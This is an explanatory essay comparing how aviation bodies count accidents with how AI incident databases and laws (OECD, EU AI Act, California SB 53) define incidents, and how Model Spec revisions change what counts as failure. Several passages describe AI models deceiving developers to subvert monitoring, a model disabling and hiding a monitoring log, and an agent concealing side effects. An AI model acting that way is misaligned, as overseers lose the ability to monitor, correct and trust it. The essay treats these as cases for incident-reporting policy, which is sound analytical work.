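# Unstable failure definitions and the missing catastrophe endpoint in AI safety measurement

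## How aviation defines and counts its failures

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through error, misuse, or the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Much of the work is measurement. Researchers, companies and regulators want to know how often systems fail, whether the rate is falling, and whether small failures warn of a very large one. To find out, they need a definition of failure and an outcome against which to check the warnings. But what counts as a failure depends on company policies, social norms and national laws, which all change, and the worst outcomes people worry about have never happened.

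Commercial aviation is a useful comparison because it more or less has both stable definitions of failure and a catastrophe endpoint to measure. Governments have shared international rules on accidents since 1951, and accidents and deaths, though rare, still occur every year. However, aviation's definitions have changed several times, most recently in the last two years, and three respectable organisations can publish three different totals for the same twelve months.

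### Counts, rates and warnings

A safety measure's *endpoint* is the outcome it is ultimately meant to track, which in aviation is usually a death or a destroyed aircraft. A *failure definition* is the rule that decides whether an event is counted. Because 85 accidents in a year would be far too many for one airline but fairly few for the whole world, statisticians divide the count by the *exposure*, the amount of activity in which the failure could have happened. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, measures exposure in flight departures. For 2025, ICAO counted 85 accidents on about 38 million flights, a *rate* of 2.2 accidents per million departures.

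Aviation's accident and death rates can move in opposite directions in the same year. ICAO's rate of fatal accidents fell by 60 per cent in 2025, from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures, while deaths rose from 65 to 78 per billion passengers. One of that year's fatal accidents was the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad. Flight Safety Foundation's *Mixed Results* (2026) counts 260 deaths there: 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 people on the ground.

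The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, has a measure that takes the size of the aircraft out of the picture. IATA calls it fatality risk and calculates it as

$$Q = \frac{V}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of flights and $V$ is the sum, over all accidents, of the share of people on board who died. Take IATA's own example of three million flights with four accidents, which killed none, all, half and half of the people on board. $V$ is 2, and the fatality risk is 0.67 per million flights. Now take three million flights with six accidents, which killed 0, 10, 20, 50, 30 and 40 per cent. $V$ is 1.5 and the risk is 0.50. The second period had more fatal accidents, and yet a passenger on a randomly chosen flight was safer in it.

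On this measure, the Ahmedabad crash contributes 241/242, or almost exactly 1. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) describes a March 2025 crash in which a turboprop went into the sea off Honduras, killing 12 of the 17 people on board. That crash contributes 12/17, or 0.71. In a plain total of deaths on board, the Ahmedabad crash counts twenty times as much as the Honduras crash.

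A *precursor* is an event or measurement that people take as a sign that the endpoint has become more likely. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused the harm in question but did not. Overheating lithium batteries are a current candidate for a precursor. Flight Safety Foundation counted 101 such events aboard passenger aircraft in 2025, up from 83 in 2024. On 28 January 2025 a fire, apparently from a power bank, gutted an Air Busan Airbus A321 at Busan airport in South Korea. The Foundation believes this was the first passenger aircraft lost in this way. Testing whether minor events predict fatal ones requires data on both, and even counts of minor events need careful interpretation. The United States accounted for 245 of the 289 battery events counted from 2020 to 2024, probably more because of how events are reported there than because of the batteries themselves.

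### What Annex 13 counts as an accident

Most of the industry starts from the definition of an accident in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that laid the foundation for ICAO. According to ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2019), the organisation's Council adopted the annex in 1951, introduced a common system for reporting accident data in 1976, and extended the annex to domestic accidents in 1994. SKYbrary's *Accident*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, reproduces the definition. An event must fall within a time window and involve at least one of three kinds of harm.

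The window runs from when anyone boards the aircraft intending to fly until everyone who boarded with that intention has got off. For an unmanned aircraft, it runs from when the aircraft is ready to move until it has come to rest and its main propulsion has shut down.

Within that window, an event is an accident if it kills or seriously injures anyone, passenger or not, who was inside the aircraft, touched or was hit by it or by a piece that had come off it, or was caught in its jet blast. *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch, 2004) lists what counts as a serious injury, including one that requires more than 48 hours in hospital beginning within seven days of the injury, any broken bone except simple fractures of fingers, toes or nose, injury to an internal organ, and second- or third-degree burns. The definition excludes injuries from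 natural causes, injuries that people inflict on themselves or each other, and injuries to stowaways hiding outside the areas open to passengers and crew.

An event with no injuries is still an accident if damage to the aircraft impairs its structural strength, performance or flight characteristics and would normally require major repair or a replacement part. Engine damage alone does not qualify, nor do small dents, burst tyres or a scraped wing tip. An event is also an accident if the aircraft is completely inaccessible or missing. An aircraft is considered missing when the official search has ended without finding the wreckage.

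ICAO attributes a death to a crash if it occurs within thirty days, a limit that is "for statistical uniformity only", according to its annex. A passenger who dies of burns on day 31 is recorded as seriously injured. The cut-off is arbitrary, but it works because everyone who follows the annex applies the same one.

The time window can exclude serious events. In July 2013 a fire broke out above the cabin ceiling of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 787 at Heathrow while the aircraft was parked, empty and without electrical power. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, points out in *Definition of Accident & Serious Incident* (2023) that this was not an accident under Annex 13 because nobody had boarded, so ICAO did not require an investigation. Yet that part of the aircraft typically has no fire detection or suppression, so the same fire in flight could have been very serious. The Air Busan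 aircraft was also stationary when fire destroyed it, but that fire counts as an accident because passengers had boarded and three of them were seriously injured. IFALPA wants ICAO to widen the definition.

How other cases are classified depends on which harm is being considered. Twice in 2025, once in the United States and once in Europe, an airliner manoeuvred in response to its collision-avoidance system and members of the cabin crew were seriously injured. Both events were near misses in the sense that no aircraft collided, but they count as accidents under Annex 13 because of the injuries.

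The exception for injuries inflicted by other people appears only in the injury clause, so on a plain reading the loss of an airliner to a missile still counts as an accident under the damage clause. IATA, by contrast, classes sabotage and war as security matters and excludes them from its operational accidents.

Aviation's official category for a bad near miss is the *serious incident*, one step below the accident. *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, from Malta's investigation bureau, BAAI, reproduces an older wording that defines it as circumstances indicating "that an accident nearly occurred". According to a note, the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". For example, two aircraft on crossing paths have a serious incident rather than an accident if one of the pilots looks up in time to avoid a collision. The British list of examples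 includes a near collision that required an avoiding manoeuvre, a take-off from a closed runway, and fuel so low that the pilot would have to declare an emergency. Serious incidents are harder to count consistently than accidents because it takes judgement to decide whether somebody nearly died, while a death is usually a plain fact.

### Three totals for 2025

ICAO counted 85 accidents in 2025, 4 of them fatal, with 387 deaths. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists 51 accidents, 8 of them fatal, with 394 deaths on board, or 429 including people on the ground and in other aircraft. IATA counted far fewer accidents than ICAO but twice as many fatal ones. Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that keeps its own accident database, counted more accidents and more fatal accidents than either.

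| | ICAO | IATA | Flight Safety Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Scheduled commercial | Scheduled and non-scheduled commercial | All types of airliner operation |
| Aircraft | Aeroplanes over 5,700 kg | 5,700 kg or more, no piston engines | Models for more than 14 passengers, some with piston engines |
| Lowest harm that counts | Serious injury or structural damage | Death, or damage above a cost threshold | Serious injury or structural damage |
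| Accidents | 85 | 51 | 101 |
| Fatal accidents | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Deaths | 387 | 394 on board, 35 others | 420 on board, 33 on the ground |

The gap in total accidents seems to come mostly from how much harm each definition requires. Under Annex 13, a flight attendant breaking an ankle in turbulence counts as an accident, even if the aircraft is undamaged. IATA would not count that event, because nobody died and the aircraft did not need expensive repairs. Turbulence accounted for 24 of the 66 accidents in ICAO's *Safety Report* (2024), which covers 2023. It also accounted for about three quarters of the serious injuries in ICAO's 2024 data, according to AirlineGeeks' *Aviation Safety Report Shows Higher Accident Count in 2024* (2025). Flight Safety Foundation counted 26 turbulence accidents in 2025, while IATA's list of its 51 accidents has no turbulence heading. The definitions of damage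 also widen the gap. IATA requires a repair bill above $1 million or 10 per cent of the aircraft's insured "hull reserve" value, whichever is lower, and says that the Annex 13 test is "unrelated to cost" and includes many events with trivial repair costs.

IATA, however, reports more fatal accidents than ICAO, most likely because it includes charter and other non-scheduled flights, which ICAO's figure leaves out.

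ICAO's announcement does not name all the crashes it counted, so it is harder to establish exactly which ones they were. Ahmedabad (260 deaths) is certainly one. A Russian turboprop that flew into the ground, killing 48, fits the announcement's description of another. That leaves 79 deaths in two accidents, which could be either of two pairs. One is the January collision near Washington between a regional jet and an army helicopter, with 67 deaths, plus the Honduran crash, with 12. The other is the same collision without the three soldiers, 64 deaths, plus the 15 people who died when a UPS cargo jet crashed at Louisville. The first pair is more probable, since ICAO reports a fatal loss of control in flight and the Honduran crash appears to have been one. In that case, ICAO's total omits the Louisville crash, and ICAO does not explain why in the announcement. The closeness of ICAO's 387 and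 IATA's 394 is also a coincidence, since ICAO's number covers four accidents and includes people on the ground, while IATA's covers eight and leaves them out.

The three organisations also disagree about causes. IATA reports no loss-of-control accidents in 2025, while Flight Safety Foundation counts six, five of them fatal. IATA put the Honduran crash under "other end state", a heading it uses partly for accidents about which it has too little information. Only 63 per cent of the accidents from 2019 to 2023 have a published final report, because investigations are slow and some reports never appear. ICAO's 2024 report still listed a 2022 crash that killed 132 people under "unknown". This hardly affects the total number of accidents, but it makes any breakdown by type less reliable.

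To address the mismatch, ICAO and IATA began calculating a joint accident rate in 2011, applying the Annex 13 criteria to both scheduled and non-scheduled flights. For 2015, ICAO reports 104 accidents in the joint count and 92 in its own series for scheduled flights. The two organizations also split the joint rate into one part for damaged aircraft and another for people hurt in aircraft with little or no damage, so that a rise in turbulence injuries would not be mistaken for a rise in crashes.

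### Definitions that move

Definitions also change within a single organisation. In 2023 IATA widened "accident" to include fatal accidents whose victims were on the ground or in another aircraft, such as a ground worker pulled into an engine. It lists those deaths in a separate column and excludes them from its fatality risk. IATA revised the definition again in 2025, and the new text requires an event to meet all of the listed criteria, including both major damage and a fatal injury. Taken literally, that would exclude the 43 accidents in 2025 that killed nobody, but in practice IATA evidently treats either damage or death as enough.

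The same year, IATA replaced one of its best-known statistics, the hull-loss rate, with accident rates for jets and turboprops. A *hull loss* is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it substantially, if the aircraft is then never repaired. It is an industry category and does not appear in the Annex 13 definition. IATA's definition covers aircraft left unrepaired "for whatever reason", including the owner's finances. An old freighter may therefore become a hull loss after a hard landing that would put a new jet in a hangar for a few months. IATA noticed that its hull-loss figures included some aircraft because they were uneconomical to repair, rather than because the damage was so severe. The category survives in part, because a declared hull loss still satisfies the damage test for an accident.

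Inflation has also changed what IATA counts. IATA has not adjusted its $1 million damage threshold for inflation since 2005. Because repairs have become more expensive, the count now includes events with milder damage that would have fallen below the threshold twenty years ago. IATA says this hides some of the real improvement in safety. Comparing the 2005 and 2024 definitions would not reveal the change, because the dollar figure is the same in both.

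The definitions in Annex 13 also change. The Maltese text exempts a short list of minor damage. The British text adds damage to windscreens, wheels and landing gear doors and damage from hail or bird strikes, among other things, to that list, so some events that meet the Maltese definition don't meet the British one. A serious incident used to require that an accident "nearly occurred" and now requires "a high probability" of one. The current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), is the thirteenth, and ICAO issued a further amendment to it in 2026.

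### Why the series remain usable

A *comparable time series* consists of counts or rates from successive periods that share one failure definition. Aviation has such series despite its changing definitions, partly because IATA announces its changes, prints the new definition in the same report as the new figures, and recalculates earlier figures. In the 2025 report, IATA warns that its numbers for recent years differ from those it published before because it has updated them to allow like-for-like comparison under the revised criteria. The latest edition is therefore the best source for a whole trend, since figures combined from older editions may not share one definition.

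Aviation organisations can recalculate their figures only because they keep records of individual events. IATA lists all 51 accidents of 2025 by date, operator, aircraft model and type. For ICAO's series, governments submit reports in a standard format. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* lists the contents, which include the class of occurrence, date, place, aircraft and phase of flight. An ICAO study group then checks each accident against the Annex 13 definition. When a definition changes, the organisations can reclassify the old cases. If they had kept only yearly totals, the figures from before and after each change would not be comparable. Exposure figures also need revision, because ICAO estimates departures for governments that have not reported them and corrects the rates when it receives better numbers.

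Using death as the endpoint also protects the count. Repair costs change with prices, and a hull loss depends on the second-hand market, but death is much harder to redefine. No committee could have made the Ahmedabad crash count as anything other than a fatal accident, for example. People can still argue about the thirty-day limit, deaths on the ground and deaths from violence, but each of these is a separate column that a reader can add or remove.

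Fatal accidents are also rare. ICAO counted 5 in 2017 (50 deaths), 11 in 2018 (514 deaths), 1 in 2023 (72 deaths) and 4 in 2025 (387 deaths). Such small counts are weak evidence of whether flying became safer from one year to the next, and IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, concedes that a single accident can move the global figures. The industry smooths them with five-year averages. IATA's average fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Measuring safety over shorter periods requires counting more common events, such as broken ankles, bent landing gear and close calls, and these are the events whose definitions keep changing.

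## How databases and laws define an AI incident

AI has no equivalent of Annex 13. An *AI incident* is, roughly, an event in which an AI system contributes to harm, but the organisations that count incidents each define the term differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database is a public archive of documents about harm from AI. According to its website, aviation has clear definitions, but people still argue about what artificial intelligence is, so the database uses "adaptive criteria" and a growing set of rules.

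A definition of an incident has to specify whether harm must have happened or only have been possible, which kinds of harm count, how severe the harm must be, how closely the AI must be connected to it, and where one incident ends and the next begins. Annex 13 settles all of this for aircraft, including a 48-hour threshold for hospital stays. Two databases, an intergovernmental organisation and two legislatures have made these choices quite differently for AI.

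### The five definitions

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has the broadest definition. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, describe an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, with an AI system "implicated" in it. The editors record what public sources allege and do not rule on whether it is true, so an entry can rest on a lawsuit that the company is still fighting. Harm includes injury, psychological harm, lost money, damaged reputations and interference with civil liberties, and it need not be severe. A court filing that somebody had to correct can qualify, but an annoyed user or a service outage cannot on its own. Dangers that nobody has tied to an event go into a separate category, the "issue".

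The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) separates actual harm from possible harm. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm: harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The OECD also defines a serious AI incident, which requires more severe harm in the same four categories, such as death or serious harm to health.

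*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definition used by the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. Under this definition, an incident must be sudden, must become public and must amount to some kind of disruption, loss or crisis. Potential harm is enough. The other definitions require neither suddenness nor publicity. If a company keeps an event quiet, AIAAIC's definition excludes it until it becomes public.

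The European Union's AI Act defines only a *serious incident*, in Article 3(49), which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reprints. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of certain laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This list is close to the OECD's for serious incidents. The main differences are that the EU leaves out communities, labour rights and intellectual property, and omits the word "serious" from its clause on rights.

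California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful ("frontier") AI models, uses the term *critical safety incident*. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury". (The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever has them can run the model.)
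- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

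Summaries of SB 53 contradict each other, partly because the law defines the term twice. The definition above is from the Business and Professions Code and governs what developers must report. The Labor Code definition, which is mainly used to identify the employees protected by the whistleblower rules, also covers stolen weights that lead to "damage to, or loss of, property". *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the property wording when discussing when reporting starts. Under the statute's text, however, developers do not have to report a theft that causes large financial losses but injures nobody. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), lists only three kinds of incident and omits deception, the only kind that can apply before anybody gets hurt.

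### Harm that happened and harm that nearly did

The EU definition leaves out near misses, and the OECD files them under hazards. AIID counts them, as "near harms", only if the AI system helped set off a chain of events that could readily have caused harm and something outside the system stopped it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, which counts as a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked as intended.

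Under this rule, if a manufacturer adds automatic shutdown to its robots, their near misses disappear from AIID, even though the robots may malfunction as often as before. In aviation, by contrast, a near collision still counts as a serious incident if the pilots swerved because their own collision-avoidance system warned them. Still, without a rule like AIID's, every dangerous request that a chatbot refuses might count as a near miss, and there would be millions of them.

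California's definition is inconsistent about whether harm is required. It counts deception without any victim, but counts stolen weights only once somebody has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues think this is wrong for theft, because the developer can see the theft but usually cannot see what the thieves do afterwards. If a criminal group used the weights to plan an attack on a hospital, the developer might never learn of the link. They argue for reporting before any harm is known when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the original event and its results. They cite as precedent the World Health Organization's rule that governments must report even a single case of smallpox.

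To test the idea, they wrote eight criteria and applied them to ten real incidents. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI played a clear role, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, but poorly for harm that built up through many small interactions. The exercise is useful for finding gaps in definitions, but ten hand-picked cases cannot show how many incidents the existing laws would miss.

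### How close the AI must be to the harm

In aviation, causation is usually easy to establish because the victim was in the aircraft or was hit by part of it, and fault doesn't affect the count. AI more often does harm through a person who reads an output, believes it and acts on it, so the definitions need some test of whether the AI made a difference.

AIID's editors ask whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the main cause. The Commission's draft applies a similar test to the Act's phrase "directly or indirectly". One of its examples is a system that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient.

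The test works for the scan because an expert can re-examine it and determine the correct reading. It works much less well for persuasion and emotional dependence. Gomez and colleagues found the question unanswerable at the level of a single conversation, and nobody can observe how a person's year would have gone without the chatbot. AIID partly avoids this difficulty by accepting allegations, and Article 73 of the AI Act does so by accepting a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link. None of the five definitions sets a time limit like aviation's thirty days, so it is unclear whether a death eight months after someone's last conversation with a chatbot is too late to count.

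The definitions also differ on harm from systems that work as designed. For example, a swindler might use a voice-cloning program to imitate a woman's grandson and persuade her to send her savings. AIID would count this as an incident because it includes deliberate misuse, and the OECD would too because its definition covers "use" as well as malfunction. It is less clear whether this would be an "incident or malfunctioning" under the EU's definition. The Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and the program performed as planned. But the draft also covers harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and fraud is one of the most foreseeable misuses of voice cloning.

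### One incident or many

A plane crash is easy to count because it involves one aircraft and one flight, but copies of one AI model can serve millions of people at once. Gomez and colleagues cite an episode in which the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. The episode could count as one incident, one per victim, or one per image.

AIID's guide would allow a campaign to be counted in more than one way. A campaign with the same actors, tools, targets and purpose can be a single incident, but separate entries are usually better when sources document distinct victims, dates or countries. The campaign and an event within it can also both have entries if each is useful to look up on its own, so the same harm can appear in the database twice. The guide also has a "variant" category for a new event in which the same system causes similar harm in a similar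 way. Editors may depart from any of these rules when following them would make a record less accurate or less fair. This flexibility is sensible for a searchable archive, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of how much harm occurred.

The laws offer less guidance. SB 53 sets its catastrophe threshold for "a single incident" but has no rule for adding up related events. The EU's regulations on computer failures at banks, which Gomez and colleagues take as a model, do require firms to group incidents that share a root cause. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the field's open problems include when an AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or several.

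Some harms do not occur as discrete incidents. By 2022, two years after AIID's launch, its review queue held a backlog of reports that described real concerns but no event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, attributed the backlog to a definition that was too "eventy", and the database created the "issue" category for such reports.

### Four cases

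The differences are easier to see with specific facts.

1. A man kills himself after months of long conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. His family sues, alleging that it encouraged him.
2. Thieves copy the weights of a frontier model from its developer's servers. The theft reaches the press, but nobody knows of any harm that has followed.
3. A frontier model doing routine work inside its developer's company switches off a monitoring log and conceals that it has done so. An engineer finds out the next day, and nobody has been hurt.
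4. For a year, a hiring tool at a large European employer ranks women below equally qualified men.

| | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC | EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide after chatbot use | Incident | Serious incident, if the chatbot contributed | Incident | Serious incident, if the chatbot contributed | Probably not |
| Stolen weights, no known harm | Issue or out of scope | Hazard | Incident | No | No |
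| Model deceives its developer | Issue, unless harm nearly followed | Hazard | Doubtful | No | Yes, if it shows materially greater catastrophic risk |
| Biased hiring tool | Incident | Incident, perhaps serious | Doubtful, because not sudden | Serious incident | No |

These verdicts come from applying the wording to the facts, and some are debatable. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so a lawyer could argue that a chatbot that encourages suicide against its developer's wishes is out of control. The phrase more naturally refers to a model that its developer can no longer direct or shut down. AIID's editors require AI to have helped cause the harm, but in the theft case the AI was only the thing stolen.

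Two of these four cases are incidents under the EU definition, and a different one is an incident under the Californian definition. The two totals therefore measure different things, and if each government published only its total, a reader might wrongly conclude that Europe had twice as much trouble with AI as California. The theft of the weights is not an incident under either law, though that case would perhaps most worry somebody concerned about catastrophe.

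Small changes to the facts can also change whether a case counts. If the model in the third case had deceived a customer instead of its developer, the case would not count under California's definition. If the evidence of bias in the fourth were a statistical study across many employers, with no identifiable decisions, AIID would record an issue instead of an incident. An event can also meet the EU definition without triggering a duty to report it. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes hiring tools but does not list general-purpose chatbots. The suicide would more likely have to be reported under Article 55, part of the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk"; act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes that duty.

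### When the law decides what counts as harm

Unlike a death, an infringement of rights often depends on which country it happens in. The EU clause covers the "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which includes the hiring tool's rejections because EU law forbids employers to discriminate by sex. Without that rule, the same tool could reject the same women and cause no serious incident, since it killed nobody and damaged no property.

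The OECD's wording makes the count more dependent on local law, because it refers to breaches of "the applicable law" and includes labour and intellectual property rights. If one country allows companies to train models on published books without a licence and another does not, the same training run is an incident only in the second. If the second country then legalises the practice, its incident count will fall even though no company has changed what it does. The OECD counts human rights violations regardless of local law, so this problem affects only the rest of the clause.

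Much of EU law, though in principle the same in all member states, consists of directives that each state writes into its own legislation. National authorities and courts then apply that legislation, so a difference between French and Polish incident counts could reflect differences in law or enforcement instead of differences in AI.

The Commission has also proposed to read the clause narrowly. Under its draft guidance, companies would report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", the Charter being the EU's list of fundamental rights. The Commission says authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. But Article 3(49) does not contain the words "large scale". If a hiring tool unlawfully rejects one woman because of her sex, that is a serious incident under the text of the Act but probably not under the draft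 guidance.

Companies would find even the narrow version hard to apply. As Gomez and colleagues point out, a developer would have to list every relevant legal obligation, decide what would infringe each one, and then find signs of infringement in its data. A developer that knows its tool rejected an applicant usually cannot tell whether the rejection was unlawful, and a court may take years to decide.

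Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, companies that sell AI as part of a medical device report only rights infringements under the AI Act. If such a device misreads a scan and the patient dies, a count of serious incidents under the Act would not include the death. The count would therefore omit some of the clearest cases of death caused by AI.

### What is in force

The European Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for issuing guidance on serious incidents. It published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Commission still listed the guidance as under preparation later that November, in its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The draft appears to be the latest version.

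Article 73 kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, although the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the delay covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which set out which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys. Article 73 is elsewhere in the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists incident reporting as in force.

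Article 73 of the EU AI Act now requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. The article will therefore probably cover almost nothing until December 2027. Even then it will miss many systems, because the Act will generally cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private company's hiring tool that goes on sale in early 2027 and never changes much might never come under the reporting rule.

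The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and commentators already disagree about them. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report OpenAI submitted. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, was reportable but future incidents may not be. The two seem to be discussing the same event. If companies sometimes file reports as a precaution, the number of reports will partly reflect their legal caution. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

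Under Article 73, reports go to national authorities, while reports about general-purpose models go to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus gives the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and that the office will also receive some serious incident reports. Someone will have to combine these records and remove duplicates to produce an EU-wide total.

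New York changed its definition before its law took effect. An earlier version of the state's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier models, tied safety incidents to a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version drops this threshold and adopts California's definition of a "critical safety incident". New York lost no data because no developer had filed a report under the old wording. The two states' counts should now be roughly comparable if officials in both states interpret terms such as "loss of control" the same way.

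### One definition or several

Sidhu and colleagues think that legal definitions must eventually be reconciled, because they determine what companies have to do. A developer that operates in both Europe and California has to check each event against two tests with different deadlines. Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Researchers also cannot add together the incident counts from the two systems. Some of the rules are starting to converge, as New York has copied California and the European Commission says it wants to align its reporting with the OECD's.

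People collect incidents for different reasons. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* mentions preventing repeats, spotting new risks, checking whether safety measures work and helping insurers estimate risk. An archive meant to help engineers learn from mistakes should include near misses and unproven allegations, because a wrong entry does little damage. A law needs a clearer boundary. In California, large developers that fail to report a critical safety incident face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and it would be unfair to impose these for misjudging what "could plausibly" have happened. It may also be too early to adopt a single definition, which would probably be built around the harms that are easiest to describe, and could be hard to change later.

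Aviation can use several definitions because its organisations keep records of individual accidents. A shared record of individual incidents would probably help AI more than a shared definition. It would need to include at least what the system did, who was hurt, how badly, and how strong the evidence is that the AI contributed. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that could be a starting point.

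Researchers can re-sort AIID's entries under another definition because the entries are public, but they won't be able to do the same with California's incident reports. The state exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law, and from January 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised and aggregated information about them. If California's total then differs from New York's, outsiders won't be able to check whether the two states had different incidents or interpreted the same wording differently.

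## Failure as the breach of a rule or norm that changes

Most of the incidents described so far hurt someone or could have. AI companies spend more of their time counting milder failures, in which an answer breaks a rule. A chatbot that writes an explicit sex scene, or tells a man that his dull poem is brilliant, may injure nobody. Whether the answer counts as a failure depends on what the company required of the chatbot at the time, so an answer that passes one year can fail the next.

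The verdict on a model's conduct can change because the developer rewrites the rule, society comes to see the conduct differently, or graders start to interpret an unchanged rule in a new way. The published failure rate then changes even if the model stays the same.

### When the developer rewrites the rule

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI released the first draft with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) and has revised it at least five times since. Each instruction in it has a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root" rule, but a user can switch off a "user-level" rule by saying so, and even hints in the conversation can override a guideline.

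Some revisions loosened the rules. In February 2025 OpenAI added a commitment to intellectual freedom, which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) explains as the principle that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion. A December 2025 revision tightened them. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which ChatGPT should not play a teenager's boyfriend or girlfriend, even if nothing graphic happens. A month earlier, a grader would have struggled to find a rule that such a role-play broke. The same role-play is still acceptable for an adult, so the verdict now depends on the user's age, which the model may not know.

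Rules also lapse when newer models no longer need them. The Spec once advised models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, because early models made fewer mistakes that way. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), newer models learn to do this in training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an update in August 2026 removed outdated guidance for older models, probably including this advice. A correct answer with no working therefore no longer seems to fall short of the Spec.

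The largest recent revision came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance and wrote new defaults on supporting people's agency and following social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

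This probably changes fewer verdicts than the headlines suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, with the most serious prohibitions unchanged. One exception is the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, which OpenAI moved from root to user level. For example, a user might tell an AI agent to free up disk space quickly and not to bother reporting what else it changes. An agent that kept quiet about the other changes was arguably in breach of the old rule, but the user's explicit instruction can excuse it under the new one. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports an AI model's assessment that users could already do much the same in practice.

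The sections on loving humanity and being curious are also no longer separate user-level rules, so an accurate but cold and incurious reply is harder to fault than it was in September.

A new version of the Spec can create failures on the day it appears. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do and concedes that the models do not yet fully follow the October text.

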